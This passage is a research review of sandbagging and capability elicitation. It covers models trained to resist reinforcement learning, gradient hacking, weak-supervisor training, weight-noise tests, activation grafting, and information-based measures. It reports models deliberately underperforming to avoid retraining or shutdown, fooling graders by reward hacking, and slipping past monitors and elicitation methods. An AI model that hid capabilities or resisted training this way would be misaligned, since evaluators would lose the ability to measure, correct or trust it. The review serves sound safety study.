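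The formula helps explain why the two models in the second setting behaved differently. One gave varying answers, so the rewards within a group sometimes differed and RL had a signal to learn from. The other failed very consistently and tended to repeat the same answer throughout a group. When it did, the rewards were equal and the advantages were zero, whether the answer was right or wrong. RL usually failed to elicit this model's hidden capability even when the researchers increased the group size from four to eight, though it succeeded in one run after roughly 500 steps.

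Partial credit makes this kind of resistance harder. Suppose a program earns a tenth of the reward for each of ten tests it passes, and in a group of eight, seven programs pass two tests and one passes three. GRPO divides each program's difference from the group's average reward by the spread of rewards in the group, so the slightly better program gets an advantage of about 2.5, the same as if it had fully succeeded and the other seven had completely failed. Jang and colleagues found their models less able to resist training on tasks with partial credit. However, both sets of programming tasks gave partial credit, and some models still resisted.

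The experiments are good evidence that RL can miss an ability, but weak evidence about how often it would. They covered one family of models and one implementation of GRPO, and a longer run or a different algorithm might have elicited the ability. Jang and colleagues also needed many rounds of work to get models that resisted RL reliably but behaved the same elsewhere.

### Monitoring, noise and correct examples

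The same models were fairly easy to catch. Jang and colleagues had another AI model, GPT-5 mini, read the models' programs and short justifications and rate how suspicious they looked. Without seeing the models' private reasoning, GPT-5 mini reliably distinguished them from smaller Qwen3 models that were simply bad at programming. It did only slightly worse when its instructions gave no hints about what to look for.

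Tice and colleagues' test, which adds random noise to a model's weights, also detected the models that were hiding a capability. As the researchers added noise, a model's programming score fell steadily when the prompt contained no sign of a test, but first rose and then collapsed when the prompt contained one.

SFT brought the ability back completely. On the biology questions with a search tool, accuracy rose from 80% to 98% after ten training steps, matching an ordinary model after RL. For BigCodeBench, the researchers trained the locked models on the best answers from a much smaller model, Qwen3-4B. The weakly locked model was back to normal after about 80 steps and the strongly locked one after about 100.

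An evaluator might not be able to repeat this, because half of the biology examples contained the sign that made the model hold back, and someone who didn't know about the sign couldn't have included it. Good examples may not exist either. Jang, Falck and colleagues point out in a summary of their work that the worry is about long, difficult tasks, where developers use RL to discover good solutions that nobody can demonstrate. The monitoring results may also be too optimistic, because these models reasoned openly about their plans to underperform, and a future model might not.

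Other remedies are meant to force the model to explore. An evaluator can suggest a particular approach and check that the model follows it. Redwood Research also proposes training several models side by side. If one of them happens to find a successful answer, the evaluator can train the others on it, so the models could hide a capability only if they all withheld the same answers.

### How often ordinary models hold back in training

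Jang and colleagues deliberately created the models that resisted RL, so the experiments above don't show whether a model would resist RL on its own. To investigate this, they told leading models that they were in RL training and that showing strong abilities in hazardous biology would lead to retraining or shutdown. They then varied how much help the prompt gave the models.

When the prompt gave little help, most models answered honestly or withheld answers for safety reasons, and few wrote anything about avoiding the effects of training. When the prompt explained the situation in full and supplied a plan for underperforming, accuracy fell by up to 58 percentage points for Gemini 3.0 Pro and by about 45 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model given such a plan may only be following instructions, so these figures are better evidence that models can underperform deliberately than that they are inclined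 to.

In a more realistic version, 12 models had to discover their situation by reading files before taking a virology test. Jang and colleagues had another model judge the attempts. It classed 23% as exploration hacking when the files contained all the information, 19% when they contained part of it and 18% (about 43 of 240 attempts) when they contained the minimum. Even though the files stated that the models were in training, the 18% figure is slightly at odds with the team's conclusion that these models lack a spontaneous tendency to exploration hack.

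Occasionally holding back would not defeat RL, though. If a model held back in 23% of its attempts, independently each time, it would do so in all eight attempts of a group only about once in 115,000 groups. Jang and colleagues found that many models reasoned about the training and then did their best anyway. More capable models released since then may behave differently.

### Gradient hacking

To defeat SFT on good examples, a model would need gradient hacking, which means influencing how training changes it. In Hubinger's example, a model commits to failing badly at the training task if it ever detects that its goal has changed. Any small change to the weights that altered the goal would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would preserve the goal.

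Hubinger thinks this is very hard because the model would have to predict how all sorts of small changes to its own thinking would affect its performance, then rearrange its thinking so that the unwanted changes appeared to worsen performance. He allows that it might be easy for a model that could edit its own weights or record its commitments in a database, but evaluators can withhold that access.

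*Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) argues that gradient hacking is highly unlikely until models can reason at length within their activations, without writing anything down. It also proposes a direct test, in which evaluators instruct a model to resist fine-tuning, train it, and compare its score with that of a copy trained without the instruction. If only the copy improves much, the model can resist. But a model that wanted to conceal this skill could let itself improve, so improvement would be weak evidence that it can't resist.

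The experimental evidence is indirect. *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?* reports that even when developers try to make a model resistant to fine-tuning, a few hundred steps of further training can undo the resistance. A model trying to resist on its own has fewer means than its developers, so it should find this even harder. This reasoning assumes that the model isn't much smarter than the developers and that their methods don't fall short just because they are immature.

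### Training under weak supervisors

Evaluators will often have only weak supervision, such as answers and grades from a less capable model. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* tested this situation and found that SFT followed by RL worked well.

According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models...*, the researchers split into two teams. The red team prepared a version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, that gave plausible but wrong answers up to 90% of the time when its system prompt told it to. The blue team tried to restore its performance on olympiad mathematics, SuperGPQA science questions and competitive programming. It had ten examples with verified answers and could use two weaker models as supervisors, GPT-4o mini and the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B. The red team knew the blue team's methods and could prepare for them.

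| Training | Share of full performance recovered |
|---|---|
| SFT on answers from GPT-4o mini | 85–94% |
| SFT on answers from Llama 3.1 8B | 40% in mathematics |
| SFT on ten verified answers | 83–99% |
| RL alone with a weak supervisor | almost none in most mathematics runs |
| SFT on weak answers, then RL | 88–99%, even with Llama 3.1 8B |

Ten verified answers worked about as well as the whole set from GPT-4o mini, so an evaluator who can pay an expert to check a handful of answers should probably do that first. The same ten examples were useless for RL, because the model almost never deviated enough from its wrong answers to produce a correct one.

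RL with a weak supervisor mostly failed for a different reason, reward hacking. The model learned to make its wrong answers sound convincing. Starting with SFT helped because it disrupted the model's habit of answering wrongly, which gave RL some correct attempts to reinforce. For example, if SFT raises a model's success rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, the share of groups of eight attempts that contain a success rises from 1 in 12,500 to 57%. SFT followed by RL worked even on a model that had already learned to fool its supervisor.

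The gains shrank when the researchers gave the model clues about whether it was in training or deployment. Recovery with the weakest supervisor dropped from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. In some runs, RL reversed some of SFT's gains, as the model learned to answer correctly in training while still underperforming in deployment.

Redwood Research described two possible effects of training a model on examples from other sources. The training might change whether the model sandbags in general, or it might only teach the model to make an exception for situations that look like training.

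The second outcome is worse for someone who wants to use the model than for someone who wants to measure it. If the model answers correctly during RL, an evaluator who keeps the training records and can check the answers will see that it has the capability. The measurement goes wrong if the evaluator relies on a separate test that the model recognises, or cannot tell which training answers were correct.

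The study covered only short questions with a single answer, and its results for those are encouraging. In longer work, a model could read the wrong data file on purpose and pass it off as a mistake. The Decoder also notes that the sandbagging in the study may have been shallower than that of a model that learned to deceive by itself.

### What a low score after training supports

Most of these difficulties depend on whether the evaluator can demonstrate good answers or at least recognise them. Joe Carlsmith's *The "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis* sets out the optimistic hypothesis that, when people can check the results, developers can usually get a model to do the tasks it is capable of, even if it is working against them. Carlsmith adds that evaluators would need to identify the exceptions in advance. Jang and colleagues' experiments suggest that one exception is a task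 where the grader is reliable but the model never makes a successful attempt.

Before trusting a low score after RL, evaluators should count the groups in which attempts earned different rewards. If there were hardly any, the model had almost nothing to learn from, and its score after training is little more informative than its score before.

| What the evaluator has | Most suitable training | What a low score then supports | What could still hide the ability |
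|---|---|---|---|
| Good demonstrations of the tested tasks | SFT, with enough examples | Strong evidence that the model can't match the demonstrators by working as they do | A different method that suits the model better; holding back on a few rare tasks; gradient hacking, which is unlikely at present |
| Reliable grading, but no good demonstrations | SFT on weaker answers or a few verified ones, then RL | Moderate evidence if many groups contained both successes and failures; very little if almost every attempt failed | Exploration hacking, including a score that rises and then stops below a threshold |
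| Neither | SFT on weak answers, then RL with a weak grader | Weak evidence, because the evaluator can't be sure that the score itself is right | Answers that fool the grader; a model that can tell training from the test or from deployment |

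## The case for examining the model's internals

Training can bring out a hidden capability without revealing why the model wasn't showing it. A sandbagging model and one that misunderstood the prompt may get the same score, but a developer has more reason to worry about the first.

The trained copy is also a modified model, and the developer may well release the original. An evaluator has to study the original to find out whether it would sabotage its developer's work. The original's behaviour may be deceptive, which is the main reason to examine its internals.

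### Testing what developers understand

Before he wrote *When can we trust model evaluations?*, Hubinger had argued that judging a model's intentions will probably require understanding how the model works. Checking a finished model for deception means competing with a capable opponent that is trying not to be caught. Preventing deception doesn't necessarily involve such an opponent, so it may be easier. Hubinger worries that if passing behavioural tests came to count as being safe, developers would have little reason to work on prevention.

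Hubinger therefore wants evaluators to test whether developers understand what kind of model they have trained and why the training produced it. Developers would have to demonstrate this understanding to a stricter standard as models became more capable. He deliberately leaves open how they should reach it. Examining a model's internals is one way, so his argument supports internals-based auditing only to the extent that such auditing produces real understanding.

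Nobody yet knows how to prove such understanding, as Hubinger admits, and he finds problems with the obvious candidates:

- Causal scrubbing tests an explanation of a model's behaviour by replacing the parts of the computation that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If the behaviour stays the same, the explanation passes. But someone could claim that every part of the model matters, which would leave nothing to replace.
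- Auditing games, such as the contest that Taylor and colleagues ran, test how well a team's tools can tell models apart. A team could have good tools and still not understand a particular model.
- Developers could try to predict how a model will behave in new situations. But they could do this by training a similar model and watching it, without understanding either model. They also can't check the predictions that matter most, such as what the model would do if it saw the factors of RSA-2048.

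Hubinger suggests a possible stopgap: requiring developers to explain each failure after it happens. This could work only while people can recover from the failures.

Most experiments so far have had a more modest aim. Researchers change a model's weights or activations without teaching it a task, then check whether it does that task better.

### Adding noise to the weights

A sandbagging model must have both the skill and some way of suppressing it, such as detecting an instruction to fail and following it. Tice and colleagues reasoned that random changes to the weights would sometimes disrupt the suppression while leaving much of the skill intact.

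They added a small random number to each weight and repeated the test at about 100 strengths of noise, up to the point where models became incoherent. They did this with five sets of random numbers and calculated

improvement ratio = best score with noise / score without noise

Honest models had average ratios between 1.00 and 1.14, and sandbagging models between 1.18 and 10.3. A simple classifier using only this ratio was right 96% of the time on models it hadn't been trained on.

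The ratio can be high even when noise has brought out little ability. Many of these models were following an instruction to answer incorrectly, so they could score below the 25% that guessing earns on four-choice questions. If a model scores 5% and the noise makes it guess at random, its score rises to 25%, for a ratio of 5, although the noisy model shows no knowledge. The original 5% could already have made an evaluator suspicious, because a model has to know many of the right answers to avoid them so reliably.

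In the most interesting case, Mistral Large underperformed without being told to. Its instructions asked for its best work, but it read a developer's note saying that it wouldn't be deployed if it did too well at arithmetic. It then answered 66.6% of 30 school mathematics problems correctly, while two noisy versions of the model answered all 30 correctly. In one example of its reasoning, the model without noise wrote that it would answer incorrectly to stay below the note's threshold. The two noisy versions never mentioned the note. The noise seems to have disrupted the model's reasoning about deployment but not its arithmetic. However, the test was small and fairly artificial, since the researchers made sure the model opened the relevant file before every question.

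Tice and colleagues warn that noise may work less well on harder tasks, where the skill may be fragile. Later results have been mixed even on multiple-choice questions. Niyigaba and colleagues tested noise on models instructed to underperform, and it raised Qwen3-32B's score on general-knowledge questions from 27% to 56% but slightly lowered that of GPT-OSS-20B. Le and colleagues tried it on eleven password-locked models and never recovered more than 3% of the gap on average. Tice and colleagues had seen large gains on both of their password-locked models, so it isn't clear why noise works on some locks and not others. Taylor and colleagues found the method unreliable and unable to distinguish sandbagging from an honest model's failure to perform at its best. A large improvement is worth investigating, but a model may still be sandbagging if noise doesn't raise its score.

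### Setting one coordinate to its honest value

Noise affects the whole model, while reference-grafting changes only a small part of its activations. Le and colleagues introduced it in a preprint in August 2026. For a password-locked model, it works like this:

1. Give the model about 40 questions, each with and without the password. Record the activations at one layer when the model reaches the end of the prompt.
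2. Subtract the average activations without the password from the average activations with it. Scale the result to length 1 to get v, the contrast direction, which points from the sandbagging state towards the honest one.
3. Calculate h·v for the activations h in each honest run. This number, the coordinate, measures how far the activations lie along v. Its average over the honest runs is t*.
4. Run the model without the password and replace its activations at that layer with

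h′ = h − (h·v)v + t*v

The subtraction removes the current coordinate and the addition puts the honest one in its place. Everything at right angles to v stays the same. To take an example with only two activations, suppose v = (1, 0), h = (−28, 5) and t* = 68. Then

h′ = (−28, 5) − (−28, 0) + (68, 0) = (68, 5)

The 5, which might carry information about the question, is unchanged.

The values −28 and 68 are the coordinates that Le and colleagues found in the locked and unlocked states of Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model. They moved the coordinate gradually from one value to the other and tested the model along the way. Accuracy stayed low at first and then rose steeply, with the middle of the rise about 61% of the way along, at

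−28 + 0.61 × (68 + 28) ≈ 31

The lock therefore opens once the coordinate is high enough. A common form of steering sets the coordinate to 0, which moves it only 29% of the way and leaves the lock mostly closed. The same edit works well in models whose honest coordinate is close to 0.

The table shows average recovery, in percent, for five of the eleven models.

| Password-locked model | Honest coordinate | Coordinate of 0 | Fine-tuning |
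|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 98 | 34 | 102 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 94 | 6 | 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | 101 | 77 | 101 |
| Llama-3-8B | 96 | 68 | 92 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 100 | 101 | 100 |

Across all eleven models, grafting recovered 94% to 101% of the gap, about as much as fine-tuning. Edits along a random direction recovered almost nothing.

The researchers grafted at up to five layers, using a search procedure that picked layers by checking how closely the edited model's answer probabilities matched those of the honest runs. In a separate comparison on Llama-3-8B, grafting at five well-chosen layers recovered 100% of the gap, while five random layers recovered 74% and all the candidate layers together recovered only 45%, apparently because so many edits distorted the model's other computations.

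These results undercut the conclusion of *The Elicitation Game* that steering can't bring out hidden capabilities. On the password-locked models released with that study, grafting recovered 99% of the gap for one version of Mistral-7B, 94% for another and 44% for Gemma-2-9B. Le and colleagues attribute the earlier failure to the choice of layers and to adding a push to the activations instead of setting the coordinate. Adding could work in principle, since a push of 96 would bring the average coordinate in Qwen2.5-1.5B from −28 to 68, but a smaller push could easily fail to reach the gate.

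Grafting was less reliable when models had to write more than a single letter. It recovered 92% to 105% of the gap on three models specialised in programming, but only 39% on a general-purpose model, and it made that model worse at programming. Le and colleagues also trained models with RL to sandbag whenever a prompt mentioned an evaluation. Grafting worked on these models when the answer was a single letter, but when they wrote freely, in three of four runs it worked only when the edit also made the writing worse.

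When grafting works, it gives unusually direct evidence that the model already had the ability. The edit writes the same value for every question, so it can't supply the answers, whereas training on correct answers might teach the model something new. Grafting is less informative about why the model underperformed, because it might raise an honest model's score too, for example if the evaluator built the contrast direction from a clear prompt and a confusing one.

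### Why circuit-broken models resist

Grafting failed on the circuit-broken model that Le and colleagues built. Recovery was −11%, which means the edited model did worse than the locked one. When the password is missing, many layers in this kind of model push the activations away from their normal values, so later layers can undo an edit made earlier.

The researchers also tried a more elaborate edit. It reproduced the unlocked activations almost exactly along the contrast direction but recovered at most 2% of the gap. An auditor who saw only those activations might have concluded that the model was unlocked.

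For the circuit-broken model from *The Elicitation Game*, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the gap when Le and colleagues looked only at which answer letter the model favoured. But the model's text was often incoherent, and recovery fell to 35% when they counted only coherent answers. Evaluators should therefore read what an altered model writes before trusting its multiple-choice score.

### When an edit comes too early or too late

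Tan, Le and Williams-King (2026), in *A Causal Model for Locating and Unlocking Sandbagging in Model Organisms*, another preprint from August, try to explain why grafting works at some layers and fails at others. In their account, early layers notice that the password is missing and write an intention to sandbag onto the contrast direction. A later layer reads this, settles on an answer and stores the answer outside that direction. A single edit should therefore work only if

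last layer that writes the intention ≤ edited layer ≤ layer where the model first settles on an answer

If the edit is made at too early a layer, later layers can restore the intention to sandbag, and if it is made too late, the wrong answer is already stored where the edit can't change it.

Tan and colleagues tested this on three models with 7 or 8 billion weights that sandbagged because of an instruction, fine-tuning or RL. Editing a single layer recovered at least 70% of the performance gap in 28 of 33 runs, and the median recovery was 96%. The layer that contributed most to the intention to sandbag was a good predictor of the best layer to edit, with a correlation of 0.84.

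The account also explains one of the failures. In a run with Qwen2.5-7B, layers were still writing the intention to sandbag after the model had begun to settle on its answer, so the best single edit recovered only 44%. Editing all the candidate layers recovered 95%.

The rule is only approximate. In one run with Llama-3-8B, layer 15 wrote most strongly and the model seemed to settle on an answer near layer 22, but single edits worked from layer 11 to layer 19. Part of the mismatch may come from how the researchers estimated the limits, since the layer that writes most strongly isn't necessarily the last to write.

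In circuit-broken models, each layer in a wide band encodes the intention and shapes the answer at the same time, so no single edit can separate the two. Median recovery was 5% or less on all three models. Tan and colleagues then tried a method they call context grafting. When a model reads a prompt, every layer stores information about each token that the model uses when processing later tokens. The researchers saved the information stored for the password and inserted it into runs without the password in the prompt. This restored the full ability, even in the circuit-broken models.

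That success was guaranteed, because the researchers prove that inserting this information has the same effect as putting the password in the prompt. They were more surprised that information from a wrong password, with different digits or a different word, worked just as well. Their proof applies to wrong passwords too, so typing those passwords would also have opened the locks. The result therefore shows that the locks didn't require the exact password. An auditor who guessed its general form could have opened them without access to the model's internals.

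### Changes among attention heads

In another preprint, Niyigaba and colleagues looked for sandbagging in how a model's attention heads work together. Attention heads are the components that move information between tokens, and a large model has many in every layer. The method draws on brain research that compared the connections between brain regions when people lie and when they tell the truth.

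The researchers asked four models 400 general-knowledge questions, once with instructions to answer correctly and once with instructions to answer incorrectly. They measured how closely the outputs of each pair of heads varied together across the questions and treated the strongest 25% of pairs as links. They then sorted the heads into groups and counted each head's links to others in its group.

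Links within groups became rarer under sandbagging in all four models, with each of the four ways of forming the groups. The drop was small, between 0.31 and 1.66 percentage points. In Mistral-24B, for example, the average head had within-group links to 7.0% of all other heads when the model was honest and to 5.9% when it was sandbagging. Rewording the honest instructions never changed the figure by more than 0.24 points, so the drop isn't just a reaction to a different prompt. But the 16 comparisons involve only four models and overlap heavily, so they are weaker evidence than 16 independent ones would be.

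Switching off the heads that lost the most links restored much of the hidden performance. Qwen3-32B's score on general-knowledge questions rose from 27% to 65%, while switching off random heads left it at 27%. The honest models lost at most 1.25 points from the same treatment. The experiment shows that some of the selected heads contribute to the low score, but Niyigaba and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the change in links causes sandbagging.

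For models with a trained lock, switching off heads added little to what prompting could do. Training small adjustments to the selected heads on correct answers worked better. It raised both password-locked Mistral models to 52% accuracy, well above their scores after ordinary fine-tuning. The internal analysis thus made fine-tuning more efficient, but five solved examples in the prompt had done about as well on one model and better on the other.

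### Finding an honest reference without the password

In their main experiments, Le and colleagues used the password to record the model's unlocked behavior. An auditor of an ordinary model has no password, and one who did could just type it and measure the full score. The near-complete recovery therefore shows that a simple edit can unlock the model, but not that an auditor could find that edit. Using the password also makes the comparison with fine-tuning uneven, because fine-tuning relies on correct answers instead.

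Le and colleagues acknowledge that getting a trustworthy honest reference is the hard part. They suggest that an auditor might get one from a reference model, or from a few examples of honest behaviour brought out in some other way. Very few examples may be enough, since on Qwen2.5-1.5B two pairs of honest and sandbagging runs recovered 97% of the gap and five pairs recovered all of it. If a prompt occasionally got past the lock, an auditor might use grafting to turn those few successes into a full measurement, provided they could tell which runs were honest.

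The examples don't have to come from the dangerous subject either. A contrast direction built from school science questions recovered about 90% of the gap on questions about hazardous knowledge. An auditor could therefore look for honest behaviour on harmless questions. However, the models in this experiment sandbagged on both subjects. If a model sandbagged only on questions about weapons, the auditor would have no sandbagged science answers to compare with the honest ones.

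An auditor also can't create the contrast by telling the model to sandbag. Directions built from such instructions recovered about 0% of the gap in models with a trained lock, apparently because prompted and trained sandbagging use different directions. Using a direction from a separately trained password-locked model recovered between 48% and 76%, but the auditor would have to guess how the original model came to sandbag.

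When Le and colleagues estimated the direction without the password, recovery fell to about 28%. They calculated which change in the activations would make correct answers to science questions more likely. The result was better than chance, but an auditor who relied on it would have badly underestimated the model's capabilities.

Niyigaba and colleagues avoided needing the password by comparing the locked models' ordinary runs with runs in which they wrote the first words of the reply themselves. Supplying those words partly unlocked the models, which gave a rough picture of how they behave when they aren't hiding what they can do. The method needs a prompt that already partly works, so it offers little help with a model that no prompt can unlock.

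*Activation Flow* (2026), a September preprint, uses correct answers and the locked model's own activations instead of honest runs. The method unlocked models that sandbagged because of an instruction or a trained lock, including two with trained locks on which grafting from honest runs had failed. The direction it found was nearly perpendicular to the one from honest runs, which suggests that the contrast direction need not be the only one that can unlock a model.

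*Activation Flow* needs correct answers, so an auditor who can use it could also try fine-tuning. Running both would still be worthwhile, because they change the model in different ways and one may succeed where the other fails. If neither raises the score, the model may lack the ability, or it may have a lock like those in the circuit-broken models, where both grafting and fine-tuning have failed.

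## Whether training reveals a capability or teaches it

When a model scores higher after training, it may have been able to do the task all along, or it may have learned something from the training. Oak, one of the sandbagging models in the UK AI Security Institute's contest, shows how hard it can be to tell. Oak underperformed on Intercode CTF, a set of hacking puzzles in which a model uses a computer's command line to find a hidden string. Its password was a small change to the indentation of the prompt's list of tools, which contained no hacking advice. With the password, Oak scored 13 percentage points higher. When Taylor and colleagues instead trained it on a single transcript of a stronger model solving a puzzle, it scored 35 points higher (their paper also gives the figure as 36), so

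recovery = 35 / 13 ≈ 2.7, or about 270%

The lock accounts for only 13 of the 35 points gained, so an evaluator without the password who attributed the whole gain to hidden performance would have overestimated the sandbagging almost threefold.

The other 22 points may come from new learning, but they could have other sources. Oak may have been performing below its best even with the password, for example by using its tools clumsily, and training on a transcript full of working commands could have corrected that. Training can also repair accidental damage. On some reasoning tasks where Oak wasn't sandbagging, it scored 8 points below the model it was made from, and training on one example raised its score by 7 points. Finally, the method made many passes over the same transcript and kept whichever version gained most on the test, which favours lucky scores.

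### When the difference matters

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes between estimating the most people could get out of a model and the most the model itself might do once deployed.

If a developer plans to publish a model's weights and is worried about misuse, it makes little difference whether the evaluator's training revealed a capability or taught it, because a malicious user could download the weights, train the model the same way and get the same result. The evaluator mainly has to judge whether that user would have as much expertise, labour and data as the evaluation team.

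Whether the model already had a skill or learned it during fine-tuning still affects the resources needed to obtain it. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, point out that people with few resources may be able to bring out an ability the model already has, whereas teaching a new one presents a higher and more predictable barrier. An evaluator can report the number of training examples and the computing time used along with the score.

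If users can only send prompts, they don't have access to a skill that the evaluator taught the model by fine-tuning it. The score after training is then too high, and the developer may add safeguards the model doesn't need, which is usually a tolerable mistake.

Whether training revealed a capability or taught it matters most when the evaluator wants to know if the model was hiding something. A developer who finds that a model has been sandbagging has to doubt its other test results too, and perhaps the training that produced the model. The developer has nothing to investigate if the evaluator only taught the model chemistry it didn't know.

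### How much a little training can teach

The main reason to attribute a gain to hidden ability is that the training was too small to teach the skill. Training on one correct example raised the performance of Cedar, the contest's other sandbagging model, above the level it reached with its password. One solved science question doesn't contain enough science to answer hundreds of others, so the model must already have had most of what it needed.

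The argument fails if the example reveals the answers to the rest of the test. The contest included a game of tic-tac-toe against a computer opponent that always responded to the same moves in the same way. After training on one transcript, most models scored close to 100%, because they could win every game by repeating the moves they had seen.

Donoway and colleagues make the argument more precise by measuring information in bits. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of p, its loss in bits is −log₂ p. A model guessing among four options has a loss of 2 bits. Their measure, excess description length (EDL), is

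EDL = (ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L

where ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i just before the model trains on it, n is the number of examples, and L is the trained model's average loss on new questions. It measures how much the model took from the examples that also helps it on questions it hasn't seen. Memorising random answers doesn't count, because this leaves the loss on new questions as high as before.

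Two hypothetical models both start with a loss of 2 bits per question and end at 0.5. The first has a loss of 2 bits on its first example and 0.5 on each of the next three, after which training stops. Its EDL is 3.5 − 4 × 0.5 = 1.5 bits. The second needs 1,000 examples, with an average loss of 1.25 bits, so its EDL is 1,250 − 500 = 750 bits. The models improved equally, but the second took in 500 times as much information, which suggests that it was learning something new.

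A bit or two of information can make a large difference if training only has to select among abilities the model already has. Donoway and colleagues point out that "4", "a simple addition problem" and "2 × 2" are all reasonable answers to "What is 2 + 2?". One example may be enough to show which kind the evaluator wants. If a model could approach a task in 1,000 equally likely ways and an example fits only one of them, the example removes about 10 bits of uncertainty, since log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10. But the model must already be able to carry out that approach.

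Donoway and colleagues offer these toy cases as illustrations. *Bits That Count*, a 2026 paper, applies the measure to real models on tasks including arithmetic, reading comprehension and science questions. It reports that bringing out an existing ability takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to perform about as well. In many cases, bringing out the ability took only a few bits from a single example. Controlled experiments linked the difference to whether the model already had relevant knowledge.

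A related approach is to limit how much of the model can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models*, a 2025 paper that Donoway also worked on, measures the smallest number of randomly chosen parameters (adjustable numbers) one has to train to reach a given score. Training between 10 and 100 parameters closed up to 50% of the gap between a model's score after initial training and its score after full fine-tuning. Closing 95% of the gap took thousands to tens of thousands. The relationship between the number of parameters trained and the share of the gap closed followed an S-shaped curve across different tasks, model sizes and model families.

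At 16 bits each, 100 parameters hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. A model seems unlikely to learn half of a broad skill from so little information. The remaining improvement needs far more parameters, so it could include more learning, but it might also consist of existing skills that are harder to elicit.

Neither measure can show that a model was sandbagging. A model that has only had its initial training has learned to continue documents, and it may do badly on an exam because it doesn't answer in the expected format. Donoway and colleagues note that models learn a format such as "The answer is X" quickly and from little information, which can cause a sudden early improvement. They recommend calculating EDL only on the part of the text that contains the answer, so that learning the format isn't mistaken for gaining the ability.

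### Models that never saw the material

If small gains in information reveal knowledge a model already has, adding knowledge it never had should take much more training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this by removing text about potentially dangerous biology from the training data and then training models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. Their stronger filter removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training.

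They then tried to add the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on scientific text about the missing subject, for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout. By contrast, Che and colleagues had needed at most 16 steps to undo most of the unlearning methods they tested. The two studies used different models and settings, so the exact ratio between these numbers isn't meaningful, but the settings probably don't explain such a large difference.

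In another experiment, O'Brien and colleagues separated hidden knowledge from missing knowledge more clearly by fine-tuning the models on WikiText, a general collection of Wikipedia articles, instead of on biology. The filtered models' scores on the biology test didn't change. But the same fine-tuning quickly undid the effect of circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on a chosen subject, in models that had seen the biology during their initial training. Unrelated articles can't have taught these models specialised biology, so the knowledge must still have been there.

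The study also shows how a score can rise when training neither reveals knowledge nor teaches it. On the original version of the multiple-choice biology test, always choosing the longest answer gets 46% of the questions right, compared with 25% for guessing. When O'Brien and colleagues trained filtered models on biology documents deliberately filled with errors, the scores often went up. They suspect that biology-themed text made the models better at exploiting shortcuts in the test. To limit this problem, they removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a version of the test in which the model never saw the options side by side.

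*Deep Ignorance* is mainly about factual knowledge. A simple procedure might take much less training to teach, as the tic-tac-toe result suggests. When the prompt included a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well even on questions about facts they hadn't learned. Someone with the weights and a library could therefore get more from such a model than its own knowledge suggests, which is another reason to test for misuse under the conditions a real user would have.

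### What reinforcement learning adds

The experiments described so far mostly concern training on text or worked examples. Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with automatically checkable answers can teach a model new ways to reason. Many recent reasoning models were trained this way. If RL only makes a model's existing solutions more likely, any gain from it shows that the model could already solve the problem, but the gain is weaker evidence if RL can also create new solutions.

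Both sides rely on a test called pass@k, in which a model makes k attempts at each problem and gets credit if at least one is correct. If the chance of success on each attempt is p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem in only 2% of attempts has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested models on mathematics, programming and problems with images before and after reinforcement learning (RL). The RL-trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. For example, on a set of science and mathematics problems called Minerva, an original model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more problems than its RL-trained version when each had 128 attempts.

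A made-up case with two problems shows how this can happen. Before RL, a model solves each problem on 2% of attempts. Afterwards, it solves one on 90% of attempts and never solves the other. Its average success rate on the first attempt rises from 2% to 45%, but its average chance of solving a problem at least once in 256 attempts falls from 99.4% to 50%.

With so many attempts, some correct answers could be lucky guesses. To check, Yue and colleagues read the original model's reasoning on the 25 school mathematics problems it solved least often, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. Lucky guesses are less of a concern in programming, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had made the models more efficient at finding solutions they could already reach. Training a model on long worked solutions from a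 stronger model did extend what it could solve, so enough supervised fine-tuning can teach new reasoning.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, object that a lower pass@256 doesn't mean the model has learned nothing. RL typically makes about eight attempts at a problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is 1/8, which implies a pass@256 of almost exactly 100%. More training on that problem can't raise pass@256 but can make the model's solutions less varied. In one of their RL runs, first-attempt scores rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the 5th and 20th passes through the training problems, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. The overall drop could hide new abilities gained over the same period.

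They looked for such abilities by tracking problems that the original model had failed to solve in 256 attempts. During ordinary RL, the model became able to solve some of these, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. The gains are weaker evidence of new abilities than they seem, because a model that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row. Given another 256 attempts and no training, it would have a 23% chance of solving the problem at least once.

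Chen and colleagues' other experiment is more convincing. They trained a model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, and its pass@256 on difficult tests rose above the original model's. Since there were no correct attempts to reinforce, the training could only make wrong answers less likely. Chance shouldn't raise pass@256, but the trained model might still have been finding solutions that the original produced very rarely.

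A small study on the other side has the same ambiguity. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a model with about 1 billion weights through RL on school mathematics. Its first-attempt score rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and its score with 256 attempts rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. They take the initial 94.5% as proof that the model already knew how to solve the problems. That is reasonable for the problems it could solve before training, but it doesn't explain the 2.4-point gain.

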